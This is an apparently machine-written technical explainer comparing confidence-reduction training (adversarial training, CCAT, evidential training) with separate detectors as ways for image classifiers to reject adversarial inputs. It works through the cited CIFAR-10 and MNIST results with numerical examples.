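# Confidence reduction versus explicit detection as defences against adversarial inputs

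## Adversarial inputs, confidence scores and the option to reject

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial input is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier mislabel it. One family of defences lets the system reject a suspicious picture instead of labelling it and pass it to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. There are two main designs. Confidence reduction trains the classifier to give adversarial inputs low confidence scores and rejects any input with a low score. Explicit detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate model or test that decides whether an input is adversarial.

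The running example is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs used in much of the research. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, dog or truck. MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is easier, and defences that look good on it often do worse on CIFAR-10.

### What the classifier puts out

For each photograph, the last layer of the network computes ten numbers called logits, one per class. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten results.

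p(k) = e^z(k) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(10))

The classifier's label is the most probable class, and its confidence is that class's probability. Suppose a photograph of a cat yields a logit of 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Raising e to each logit gives 148.4, 7.4 and eight 1s, which sum to 163.8. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 90.6% for "cat", 4.5% for "dog" and 0.6% for each other class.

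Adding the same amount to all ten logits doesn't change the confidence, because confidence measures how far one class leads the others. It doesn't measure how closely the picture resembles the cats in the training data. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, when all the logits are equal.

### Perturbation budgets

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original picture x. A norm measures the size of δ, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the experiment allows. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change in one place is acceptable if the rest of the picture hardly changes. The L0 norm counts how many pixels differ. On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. These norms only approximate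 whether two pictures look the same to a person, but they give attackers and defenders a common rule.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small changes can fool a classifier. It starts from a linear classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change increases the sum, which rises in total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If m is 0.1 (a figure chosen for illustration) and pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 raises the sum by 9.6. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on average, because its changes cancel out.

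Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes whether raising each pixel value would increase the classifier's loss (the number that training minimises), then in a single step moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can change and can query. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or build a substitute model and look for images that fool it, which often fool the target too.

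An attacker may or may not know the rule a defence uses to reject inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguished three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier without knowing there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, and can search for a picture that fools the first and passes the second. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Success against a zero-knowledge attacker is weak evidence for a defence, since anyone who learns of the detector can change the attack.

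### Wrong with high confidence

The simplest defence, rejecting every picture that an ordinary classifier labels with confidence below, say, 90%, fails because an attacker can push the confidence in a wrong label above the threshold. The cat photograph had logits of 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". Suppose the weighted sum in the linear example is the gap between those two logits, which the attacker can move by 9.6. If the movement is split evenly, "dog" rises by 4.8 to 6.8 and "cat" falls by 4.8 to 0.2. With the other eight logits at 0, the powers are about 898 for "dog", 1.2 for "cat" and 8 for the rest together, so softmax gives "dog" a probability of 99.0%.

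An adversarial change to a photograph of a cat can make a classifier more confident in the wrong label than it was in the right one, even though the picture still shows a cat. Any confidence threshold that rejects the altered photograph then also rejects the original.

When Goodfellow and colleagues applied their one-step attack to a CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, the network mislabelled 87.15% of the images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. That attack did not specifically aim for high confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the attacker set how far the wrong class's logit must lead all the others. With ten classes, a lead of 5 guarantees a confidence of at least 94%. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) still describes this as the weakness of scores taken directly from an ordinary classifier's output, which require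 little computation but may miss attacks that produce confident errors.

### Adversarial training, the baseline

The obvious alternative to rejecting such pictures is to teach the classifier to label them correctly. Adversarial training does this by making adversarial inputs during training and training on them with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work uses:

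minimise over w the average, over training pictures, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here w denotes the network's parameters, f the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation δ that gives the largest loss while the network is held fixed. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the parameters to make that largest loss as small as possible. If the loss were small for every permitted δ, no attack within the budget could succeed.

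Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small fast-gradient-sign steps and pulls the picture back inside the budget after each one. To check whether PGD was missing perturbations with much higher loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but certified robustness requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget works.

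Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest white-box attacks they tried, and 64% under weaker black-box attacks. On MNIST the white-box figure was above 89%. Accuracy under attack has improved slowly since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures and 0.00% under attack at 8/255. The leading entry, an adversarially trained network from 2024 that used 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% on clean pictures and 73.71% under attack. Another entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% in the standard test but fell to 73.10% under an attack better suited to it. All these figures for accuracy under attack are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them.

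The leading model still loses 20 points of accuracy under attack, and most of the robust models are also less accurate than ordinary ones on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 category with ordinary models. The robust models average 87.49% accuracy on clean pictures and 53.44% under attack. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

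Adversarial training has two further limits that matter for rejection. Its protection tends to end at the edge of the threat model used in training, so a slightly larger budget or a different norm brings the errors back. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) suspected that this happens because the training target requires high confidence on every altered image. The remaining errors can also be confident. An early adversarially trained MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested erred on only 17.9% of adversarial inputs, down from 89.4%, but its average confidence in those errors was 81.4%.

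### The option to reject

Letting a classifier abstain is an older idea than defending it against attackers. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) describes the classical version, in which the predictor incurs the usual loss when it gives a label and a fixed penalty c when it rejects. The paper states that the best possible rule is to give a label when its expected loss is at most c and to reject otherwise. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the probability that the label is wrong. With c at 0.1, the rule accepts labels that are at least 90% likely to be right.

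A confidence threshold is therefore the right rule for rejecting inputs if the confidence equals the true probability that the label is correct. That condition fails for the altered cat photograph, because the classifier assigns 99% confidence to a plainly wrong label. Confidence reduction and explicit detection are both attempts to restore a usable signal for rejecting such inputs.

A classifier that can reject inputs gives each picture the correct label, a wrong label or no label. Rejecting an unaltered picture of a cat is a false rejection, and the fallback then has to handle a picture that the classifier should have labelled. If the attacker has altered the picture so that the classifier would label it "dog", rejecting it is a success, because nobody receives the wrong label. The attacker wants a missed attack, in which the system accepts the altered picture with its wrong label.

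In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) turned this into a strict test for a single picture. The system must label the original correctly, and it must either correctly label or reject every altered version within the budget. Without the condition on the original, a system that rejected everything would pass.

Researchers expected rejecting adversarial inputs to be easier than labelling them correctly. To label an altered photograph of a cat correctly, the classifier must recover "cat" from an image designed to hide it, while to reject the photograph the system only has to detect that something is wrong. Any classifier that labels every altered version correctly also succeeds when rejection is allowed, so allowing rejection cannot make the task harder. By 2017 many proposals to label adversarial inputs correctly had failed, and Carlini and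 Wagner describe how the field turned to detection instead. They examined ten detection schemes from seven papers, nearly all of them recent. Some of the schemes looked for statistical traces that attacks were supposed to leave in the image or in the network. Tramèr later proved that the advantage of detection is much smaller than people had assumed.

### Two places to get the signal

Take the cat photograph once more, altered so that an ordinary classifier calls it a dog with 99% confidence.

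Confidence reduction changes the classifier's training. Stutz and colleagues generate adversarial inputs during training, as in adversarial training, but the further the altered picture lies from the original, the closer they move the target probabilities to 10% for each of the ten classes. If the training works, the altered cat picture gets nearly equal probabilities for all ten classes. Its highest might be 15%, so a threshold rejects the picture, while clean photographs keep their high scores. The same network supplies both the label and the confidence score used to reject inputs.

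Explicit detection leaves the classifier's 99% confidence in "dog" unchanged and uses a second component to score the input separately. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's version, this component is a verifier, a network that starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on adversarial inputs while the classifier stays fixed. The system looks up the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 3%, the system rejects the picture, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

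Tramèr defines a detector as any classifier with one extra possible output, "reject". A classifier with a confidence threshold fits this definition, because it gives its top label when its confidence is high enough and rejects otherwise. Results about detectors in this broad sense therefore apply to confidence reduction too. Both designs can also use the same kind of score, since the verifier's score is itself a softmax probability. They differ in which model the engineer trains to produce the signal. In confidence reduction it is the classifier itself, so the training can also change the labels. Explicit detection avoids this by using a separate component.

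## Training a classifier to be less confident on adversarial inputs

Confidence reduction needs a classifier whose confidence falls as images get further from the training data. Some classifiers behave this way because of how they compute their output, but most deep networks must be trained to do so.

### Networks that are confident only near familiar inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues observed the desired behaviour in an older type of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network. Each output unit stores a point μ that acts as a prototype of its class, and computes the probability that the class is present from the position of the input x relative to that point:

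p(class present | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀ β (x − μ))

The matrix β controls how quickly the probability falls. The exponent is zero at the prototype and negative elsewhere. If the probability falls equally fast in all directions and reaches 50% at a distance of 1, it is 6.25% at a distance of 2 and 0.2% at 3. The output of a linear unit, by contrast, keeps rising as long as the input moves in the direction of its weights.

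Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several MNIST classifiers with their one-step method, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise linear units, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. A shallow RBF network mislabelled 55.4%, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The RBF network's confidence can fall below 10% because each unit gives a separate probability for its own class, whereas softmax makes the ten probabilities sum to 100%, so the highest is always at least 10%.

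The networks also differed on images of random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 of these images and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of them and the RBF network on none.

These results show that a classifier can be wrong without being confident, but they don't show that a threshold would stop a determined attacker. The attack did not search for confident errors, and the averages don't show how many clean digits also had low scores. The RBF network was also a poor classifier. Each of its units responds to one region of the input space and does not tolerate ordinary transformations of a picture, so the network generalises badly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

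*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) describes a later attempt that puts RBF units in the last layer of a deep network and adds a rejection threshold. The networks resisted several attacks but classified slightly less well. Relatively few adversarial inputs transferred between them and ordinary convolutional networks.

In another experiment, closer to the methods that followed, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network not to recognise digits in random noise. Its error rate on such noise fell to zero without harming its accuracy on clean digits, but one fast-gradient-sign step applied to the noise fooled it again. Low confidence on random examples did not carry over to examples that an attacker had chosen, which suggests that the training has to include an attack.

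### Low confidence as a by-product of adversarial training

Standard adversarial training already includes an attack, though it aims to produce correct labels. Wu, Jang and colleagues argued in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2018) that this training also makes confidence more informative, so a network that still makes many errors under attack should make few of them with high confidence.

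Their proof uses the average worst-case loss, the quantity that adversarial training minimises. Call it R. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on a picture is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If some altered version gives a wrong class a probability of at least p, the correct class has at most 1 − p, so the worst-case loss for that picture is at least −ln(1 − p). Only a limited share of pictures can have such a large loss without raising the average above R. This is Markov's inequality, and it gives

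share of pictures with a wrong label at confidence p or more ≤ R / (−ln(1 − p))

If R is 0.5, at most 10.9% of pictures can have an altered version within the budget that receives a wrong label with 99% confidence. The limit is 21.7% for 90% confidence and 72.1% for errors at any confidence, since the correct class has a probability of at most 50% whenever the label is wrong. Wu and colleagues showed that this last limit cannot be improved without further assumptions. A moderately successful round of adversarial training can therefore rule out most confident errors while leaving many unconfident ones, which a confidence threshold can reject.

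With a squared loss, (1 − probability of the correct class)², the limit is R / p², which approaches R rather than zero as p approaches 100%. Cross-entropy gives a stronger guarantee because its penalty grows without bound as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the attack keeps the average loss, R, high. If R is 2, up to 43% of pictures may have an error at 99% confidence and up to 87% at 90% confidence. R is also an average over all possible pictures and permitted changes, so an engineer can only estimate it from a finite sample and an imperfect attack.

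Wu and colleagues tested the idea on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, using attacks they had modified to produce confident errors. Confidence separated right labels from wrong ones well for small perturbations, but no longer did so as the L-infinity budget approached 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. Wu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training itself needed to change to defend against perturbations of that size.

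They also proposed using confidence to correct a label instead of rejecting the picture. Their method searches a small neighbourhood of the picture for a point where the network is more confident, with an optional penalty for distance, and uses the label at that point. The search has to stay within the region where confidence is reliable, which limits the size of attack it can correct. If confidence is reliable up to a distance of 5 from a clean picture and the search radius is 2, the method could correct attacks of size 3 at most.

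### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz and colleagues made low confidence an explicit aim. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), still alternates between attacking the network and training it, but changes both the attack and the probabilities that the network learns to produce.

Standard adversarial training looks for the perturbation that minimises the probability of the correct class. Once the system can reject, that may not be the most dangerous perturbation. Suppose one altered version of a cat photograph gives "cat" 1% and each of the other nine classes 11%. Another gives "cat" 10% and "dog" 90%. The cross-entropy loss is 4.6 for the first picture and 2.3 for the second, so an attack that maximises loss prefers the picture with 11% for each wrong class. A threshold would reject that picture and might accept the 90% dog. CCAT's training attack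 therefore maximises the highest probability among the wrong classes:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ) ]

Here f_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, and y is the correct class. The attack doesn't fix the wrong class in advance. It takes 40 gradient steps per picture during training and keeps a step only if it raises the objective. It starts from either the original picture or a random perturbation of it, whose size is drawn uniformly between zero and the full budget, ε. Sampling uniformly from the whole permitted region would almost always give a size close to the maximum, because at least one of the 3,072 pixel values would almost certainly change by nearly ε.

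When the attack has finished, CCAT calculates the target probabilities for the altered picture. They are a mixture of the correct label and a uniform distribution over all K classes:

target = λ × (100% for the correct class) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

The weight λ is 1 for an unaltered picture and 0 for a perturbation that uses the whole budget. The exponent ρ controls how steeply it falls in between. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10 in their main experiments. With ten classes, the formula gives these targets:

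| Share of budget used | λ at ρ = 10 | Correct class at ρ = 10 | Each other class at ρ = 10 | Correct class at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.599 | 63.9% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 0.349 | 41.4% | 6.5% | 91.0% |
| 25% | 0.056 | 15.1% | 9.4% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 0.349, so the target probability for the correct class is 0.349 plus a tenth of the remaining 0.651, or 0.414. At half the budget, the target is almost uniform. The budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.03, so a tenth of it is 0.003, less than one step on the colour scale from 0 to 255. The target probability for the correct class therefore falls below 50% for changes too small for an ordinary image file to record.

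The network is trained on these targets with the cross-entropy loss, now summed over all ten classes. Suppose the altered cat picture uses the full budget and the network gives "dog" 99%, with the other 1% split evenly among the remaining classes. The loss against the uniform target is then about 6.1. It would fall to 2.3, the minimum for that target, if the network gave every class the same probability. Training therefore reduces the confidence in "dog" without raising the probability of "cat" above 10%.

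If every training picture were altered by the full budget, the targets would contain no information about the labels, and a network that always gave 10% to each class would fit them perfectly. CCAT avoids this by attacking only half of each batch, so a batch of 100 contains 50 altered pictures and 50 different, unaltered ones with their normal labels. After training, the engineer sets the confidence threshold using clean pictures that the network labels correctly. Stutz and colleagues set it to reject at most 1% of them.

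They also trained variants of the method to find out which parts mattered. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ordinary adversarial training had an error rate of 54.9% under attack after thresholding. Training with the confidence-maximising attack but keeping the correct labels as targets lowered this only to 52.5%, while full CCAT lowered it to 38.5%. The mixed target clearly helped there, but not on CIFAR-10, where the three rates were 60.9%, 61.5% and 63.0%. Raising ρ from 1 to 10 reduced CCAT's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 72.4% to 63.0%, though the rate did not fall steadily between those values. On SVHN, ρ = 6 did best.

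CCAT relies on the threshold to reject wrong predictions, because it does not train the network to classify altered pictures correctly. Without the threshold, the CIFAR-10 network trained with ρ = 10 had an error rate of 95.0% under the same attack.

### Why low confidence may extend beyond the budget

CCAT trains only on L-infinity perturbations of limited size but is meant to resist other perturbations too. Stutz and colleagues based this hope on how a network is likely to behave in regions where it was not trained.

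Adversarial training with correct labels requires a network to be highly confident in "cat" for every image within the perturbation budget around a cat photograph. Farther away, the label has to change in some directions because they lead to photographs of dogs. A network that has learned to be confident everywhere may switch abruptly from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog", and nothing in its training prevents the switch from happening just outside the budget.

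A uniform output creates no such conflict, because 10% for every class is a reasonable answer both for an image between a cat and a dog and for one that resembles neither. The steep fall in λ also helps. With ρ = 10, the target hardly changes between half the budget and the full budget, whereas with ρ = 1 the target probability of the correct class would still fall from 55% to 10%. With ρ = 10, the network therefore learns an almost flat, low-confidence output near the edge of the region, which it can continue beyond the edge without a new change of direction.

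To test whether networks behaved this way, Stutz and colleagues blended pairs of test images in gradually changing proportions. Between an MNIST "2" and a "7", the CCAT network quickly moved to nearly equal probabilities and became confident again only close to the 7. An adversarially trained network gave confident labels throughout, even for blends that looked like no digit. When they followed the direction of an attack further, the adversarially trained network often switched to a confident wrong label soon after passing the training budget, while the CCAT network usually kept its probabilities nearly equal.

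These plots support the explanation, but they cover only a few images and directions. The loss function does not constrain the network outside the training region, so low confidence there is only a tendency. In the main experiments, low confidence extended well to several other kinds of change to the input, but largely failed to extend on CIFAR-10 when the L-infinity budget doubled.

### Two classes within one budget

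Stutz and colleagues also argued that CCAT should reduce accuracy on clean inputs less. They proved this for a problem with only two possible inputs, the numbers 0 and ε. The input 0 always belongs to class 2, and ε always belongs to class 1. An attacker with a budget of ε can turn either input into the other.

Suppose 30% of inputs are 0 and belong to class 2, while 70% are ε and belong to class 1. Adversarial training computes the loss for each input at the point, 0 or ε, where the network assigns the input's class the lower probability. Different outputs at the two points can only increase the total loss, so the best network outputs 70% for class 1 and 30% for class 2 at both. It therefore labels every input as class 1 and misclassifies the 30% that belong to class 2. Using clean inputs for half of each batch leads to the same solution.

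CCAT gives attacked inputs a different target. A perturbation from one point to the other uses the full budget, so λ is 0 and the target is 50% for each class. At the point 0, the network therefore sees clean inputs with weight 0.3 and a target of 100% for class 2, together with attacked inputs with weight 0.7 and a target of 50% for each class. The best output is their weighted average:

probability of class 2 at 0 = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

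At the point ε, the clean inputs have weight 0.7 and the attacked ones 0.3:

probability of class 1 at ε = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

Both points get the right label, so the error on clean inputs is zero. The proposition holds even if λ is not exactly 0 at the full budget, as long as it is smaller than both p0 / (1 − p0) and (1 − p0) / p0. For p0 = 0.3, this means smaller than 0.43.

The result concerns accuracy on clean inputs and does not show that CCAT resists attacks in this problem. An attacker who changes 0 to ε produces an input identical to a genuine member of class 1. CCAT labels both class 1 with 85% confidence, so no confidence threshold can reject one and accept the other. If the system accepts both clean points, the attacker can cause an error on either of them. The adversarially trained network always predicts class 1, so it is right on 70% of inputs with or without an attack.

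Stutz and colleagues present the example as evidence of both accuracy and robustness, but it is better evidence of accuracy. It shows that training for high confidence in conflicting labels can make a network stop predicting a smaller class, and that a uniform target can prevent this. The example is most relevant to larger perturbation budgets, where the permitted region around one picture may include genuine pictures of another class.

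### Evidential adversarial training

A more recent method lets the network be confident under attack, as long as its confidence remains trustworthy. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found that several forms of adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but made it harder to tell right labels from wrong ones by their uncertainty. Their alternative, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), changes both the network's output and how it learns.

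For each class, the network produces a number of zero or more called evidence. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The sum of the parameters is the strength S. The network's probability for class c is the average under this distribution:

probability of class c = α_c / S

Suppose a cat photograph produces 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for any other class. The parameters are 91 for "cat" and 1 for each other class, so S is 100 and the probabilities are 91% and 1%. With 10 units of evidence for "cat", its parameter would be 11 and S would be 20, giving a probability of 55%. With no evidence, every class would have a parameter of 1 and a probability of 10%.

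A high strength S means the distribution is concentrated around its average. Sournac and colleagues note that the variance of any class probability is at most 1 / (4(S + 1)). The standard deviation is therefore at most about 5 percentage points for S = 100 and about 15 for S = 10.

The system does not reject on strength directly. It calculates the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread, and rejects a picture if the result exceeds a threshold:

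entropy = − sum over c of (α_c / S) × ln(α_c / S)

The clean cat picture, with 91% for "cat", has an entropy of 0.50. If the evidence were split into 45 units for "cat" and 45 for "dog", each would have a probability of 46% and the entropy would be 1.08. An entropy threshold of 1 would accept the clean picture and reject one with the split evidence. Ten equal probabilities give the maximum entropy, 2.30, whether they come from no evidence or from large, equal amounts of evidence for every class.

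On clean pictures, training rewards a high average probability for the correct class and penalises evidence for wrong classes. On altered pictures, it uses an alignment loss that measures the difference between the logarithms of the clean and altered Dirichlet parameters. A PGD attack first searches within the budget for the perturbation that makes this difference as large as possible. Training then adjusts the network to make the difference small, while still fitting the clean labels:

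total loss = clean evidential loss + β × D(ln α, ln α_adv)

D measures the mismatch between the two sets of parameters. Sournac and colleagues chose a variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. β sets the weight given to alignment. The correct label appears only in the clean loss, so the target for the altered picture is whatever the network computes for the clean one.

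Logarithms are useful here because they turn proportional changes in evidence into additive ones. If the logarithm of each parameter changes by at most r, each parameter and the total strength change by a factor of at most e^r, and each class probability by a factor of at most e^(2r). For the clean cat picture with r = 0.1, each of the nine wrong classes can rise from 1% to at most 1.22%, so "cat" keeps at least 89%. A further inequality limits the change in entropy to about 0.14. The entropy started at 0.50, so the picture would still pass a threshold of 1.

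This chain of inequalities shows why aligning the parameters should stabilise decisions to accept or reject. It doesn't certify a trained network, because nobody has proved that the parameters will move by no more than 0.1 under every permitted attack. And if the network confidently mislabels the clean picture, successful alignment keeps it confidently wrong on the altered version too.

Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method on CIFAR-10 and measured the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The full method averaged 71.51%, which fell to 20.11% without the alignment loss. Aligning the class probabilities instead of the logarithms of the parameters gave 64.64%, and aligning the parameters themselves gave 67.32%. Replacing the special training attack with an ordinary cross-entropy attack mattered far less, giving 71.26% and slightly better results on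 the main measure of rejection quality. Part of the gain came from adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique that also disturbs the network's weights during training, and the average was 68.46% without it.

Sournac and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that ordinary training losses cannot guarantee that an evidential method learns a faithful distribution over class probabilities, so the strength may not accurately measure the network's uncertainty. A rejection rule can tolerate some inaccuracy, since it only needs wrong labels to have higher entropy than right ones. In Sournac and colleagues' benchmark, EV-AT gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than six earlier adversarial training methods, but CCAT was not among them.

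### Stable uncertainty or forced low confidence

For a cat photograph altered by the full budget, CCAT trains the network to assign 10% probability to every class, even if "cat" would still have been its top label. EV-AT trains it to produce the same evidence as for the clean photograph, which in the example means 91% for "cat". If both methods worked perfectly, CCAT would reject the altered photograph and EV-AT would label it correctly.

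EV-AT is therefore closer to standard adversarial training than to strict confidence reduction, although Sournac and colleagues illustrate it as pushing adversarial inputs towards higher entropy. No term in the loss directly rewards high entropy on altered pictures, but limiting how far the evidence moves could still raise it. To turn a confident "cat" into a confident "dog", an attacker has to remove nearly all the evidence for one and create a similar amount for the other. If training makes such large changes difficult, an attack may get only as far as the picture with 45 units for each, where the entropy is high enough for rejection.

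The difference also affects how the two methods may behave on perturbations larger than the training budget. CCAT trains the network to give low-confidence outputs, which can plausibly continue into unfamiliar regions. EV-AT keeps the network's confident predictions confident up to the edge of the budget, so Stutz and colleagues' objection to adversarial training may apply to it too. Sournac and colleagues tested a range of L-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10, but none larger than the standard 8/255.

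## Detectors that run beside the classifier

A separate detector computes a single score from the picture or from numbers the classifier computes from it. The system then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to accept the picture. Detectors differ mainly in what the score measures. Many use the classifier's activations, the outputs of its intermediate layers. Others change the picture slightly and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

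### A second network on the classifier's features

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small convolutional network to one layer of a classifier. The network takes that layer's activations as input and outputs an estimated probability that the image is adversarial.

The classifier was trained in the ordinary way and its parameters were frozen. Adding one adversarial version of every training picture doubled the dataset. The detector then learned to output 0 for the originals and 1 for the adversarial versions.

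Metzen and colleagues tried the detector at five depths in a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.3% accuracy. A middle layer worked best against the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version. At that depth the network has extracted some abstract features but still keeps the full 32 by 32 resolution. The deepest position worked best against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between two classes.

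The L-infinity budgets were small, from 1 to 4 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. Metzen and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on an equal mix of clean and altered pictures, where guessing gives 50%. It exceeded 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. The result was surprising because people cannot see these changes, but 80% is low for a working system, since a detector that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of picture rejects one clean photograph in five.

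Metzen and colleagues suggested that the attacks leave a regular pattern. Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, and an attack moves an image slightly out of that part towards a nearby class boundary. A detector can learn the directions of these moves if they are consistent.

How well a detector transfers to another attack depends on how similar the two attacks' perturbations are. Detectors trained on small perturbations also worked on larger ones from the same attack, but those trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. Detectors trained on the multi-step attack did well against the one-step attack, but the reverse was not true.

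A detector can also fail to learn a trace that is present in its training examples. In an experiment with ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, one detector trained on a weak L2 attack never did better than chance. Another detector, trained on the same attack with three times the perturbation limit, recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy.

### Distance from the training pictures

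Instead of learning what attacks look like, a detector can measure how unusual a picture's features are. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start with the activations f(x) of the last layer before the logits. From the training pictures they compute the average activations μ_c for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. The matrix records how much each feature varies around its class average and which features tend to vary together. The score is

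M(x) = max over c of [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

The expression in brackets is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to normal variation. The score is zero at a class average and becomes more negative farther away. The system rejects a picture whose score falls below a threshold.

Lee and colleagues chose this distance because a softmax network's features may be roughly Gaussian within each class. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features is exactly a softmax over linear logits. This does not prove that a softmax network's features are Gaussian. As a check, Lee and colleagues labelled test pictures by the nearest class average and got about the same accuracy as with softmax.

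A small example shows what the distance adds to the confidence. Suppose a network has only two features and two equally common classes, "cat" and "dog". The average features are (2, 2) for cats and (6, 6) for dogs. Each feature has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so a picture that is high on one feature is usually high on the other too. If a picture's features differ from a class average by a and b, its squared distance from that average is

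d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

For example, a genuine photograph of a dog might have features (5, 5), and an attacker might alter a photograph of a cat so that its features become (6, 4).

| | Genuine dog | Altered cat |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (5, 5) | (6, 4) |
| Squared distance from the cat average | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Squared distance from the dog average | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Softmax probability of "dog" | 98.8% | 98.8% |
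| Score M | −1.1 | −11.1 |

The softmax probability depends only on the difference between the two squared distances, which is 8.9 for both pictures, so no confidence threshold can separate them. The score M can, because it uses the distance from the nearest class average instead of the difference. Ordinary Euclidean distance would separate the pictures much less clearly, since they are 1.4 and 2.0 from the dog average. The altered cat stands out mainly because its two features differ in a way that is rare in training pictures.

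The engineer sets the threshold by deciding what share of clean pictures the system may reject. With two Gaussian features, 5% of a class lies at a squared distance of more than 5.99 from the class average, so a threshold of −5.99 rejects 5% of clean pictures. This threshold accepts the dog and rejects the altered cat. Only about 0.4% of genuine dogs would lie farther from the dog average than the altered cat does. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so the engineer would take the threshold from the scores of clean pictures kept out of training.

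Lee and colleagues calculated the basic score at several layers of the network and added the results, with a weight for each layer. They also moved each test picture a small step in the direction that raises its score, because this widened the gap between the scores of normal and abnormal pictures.

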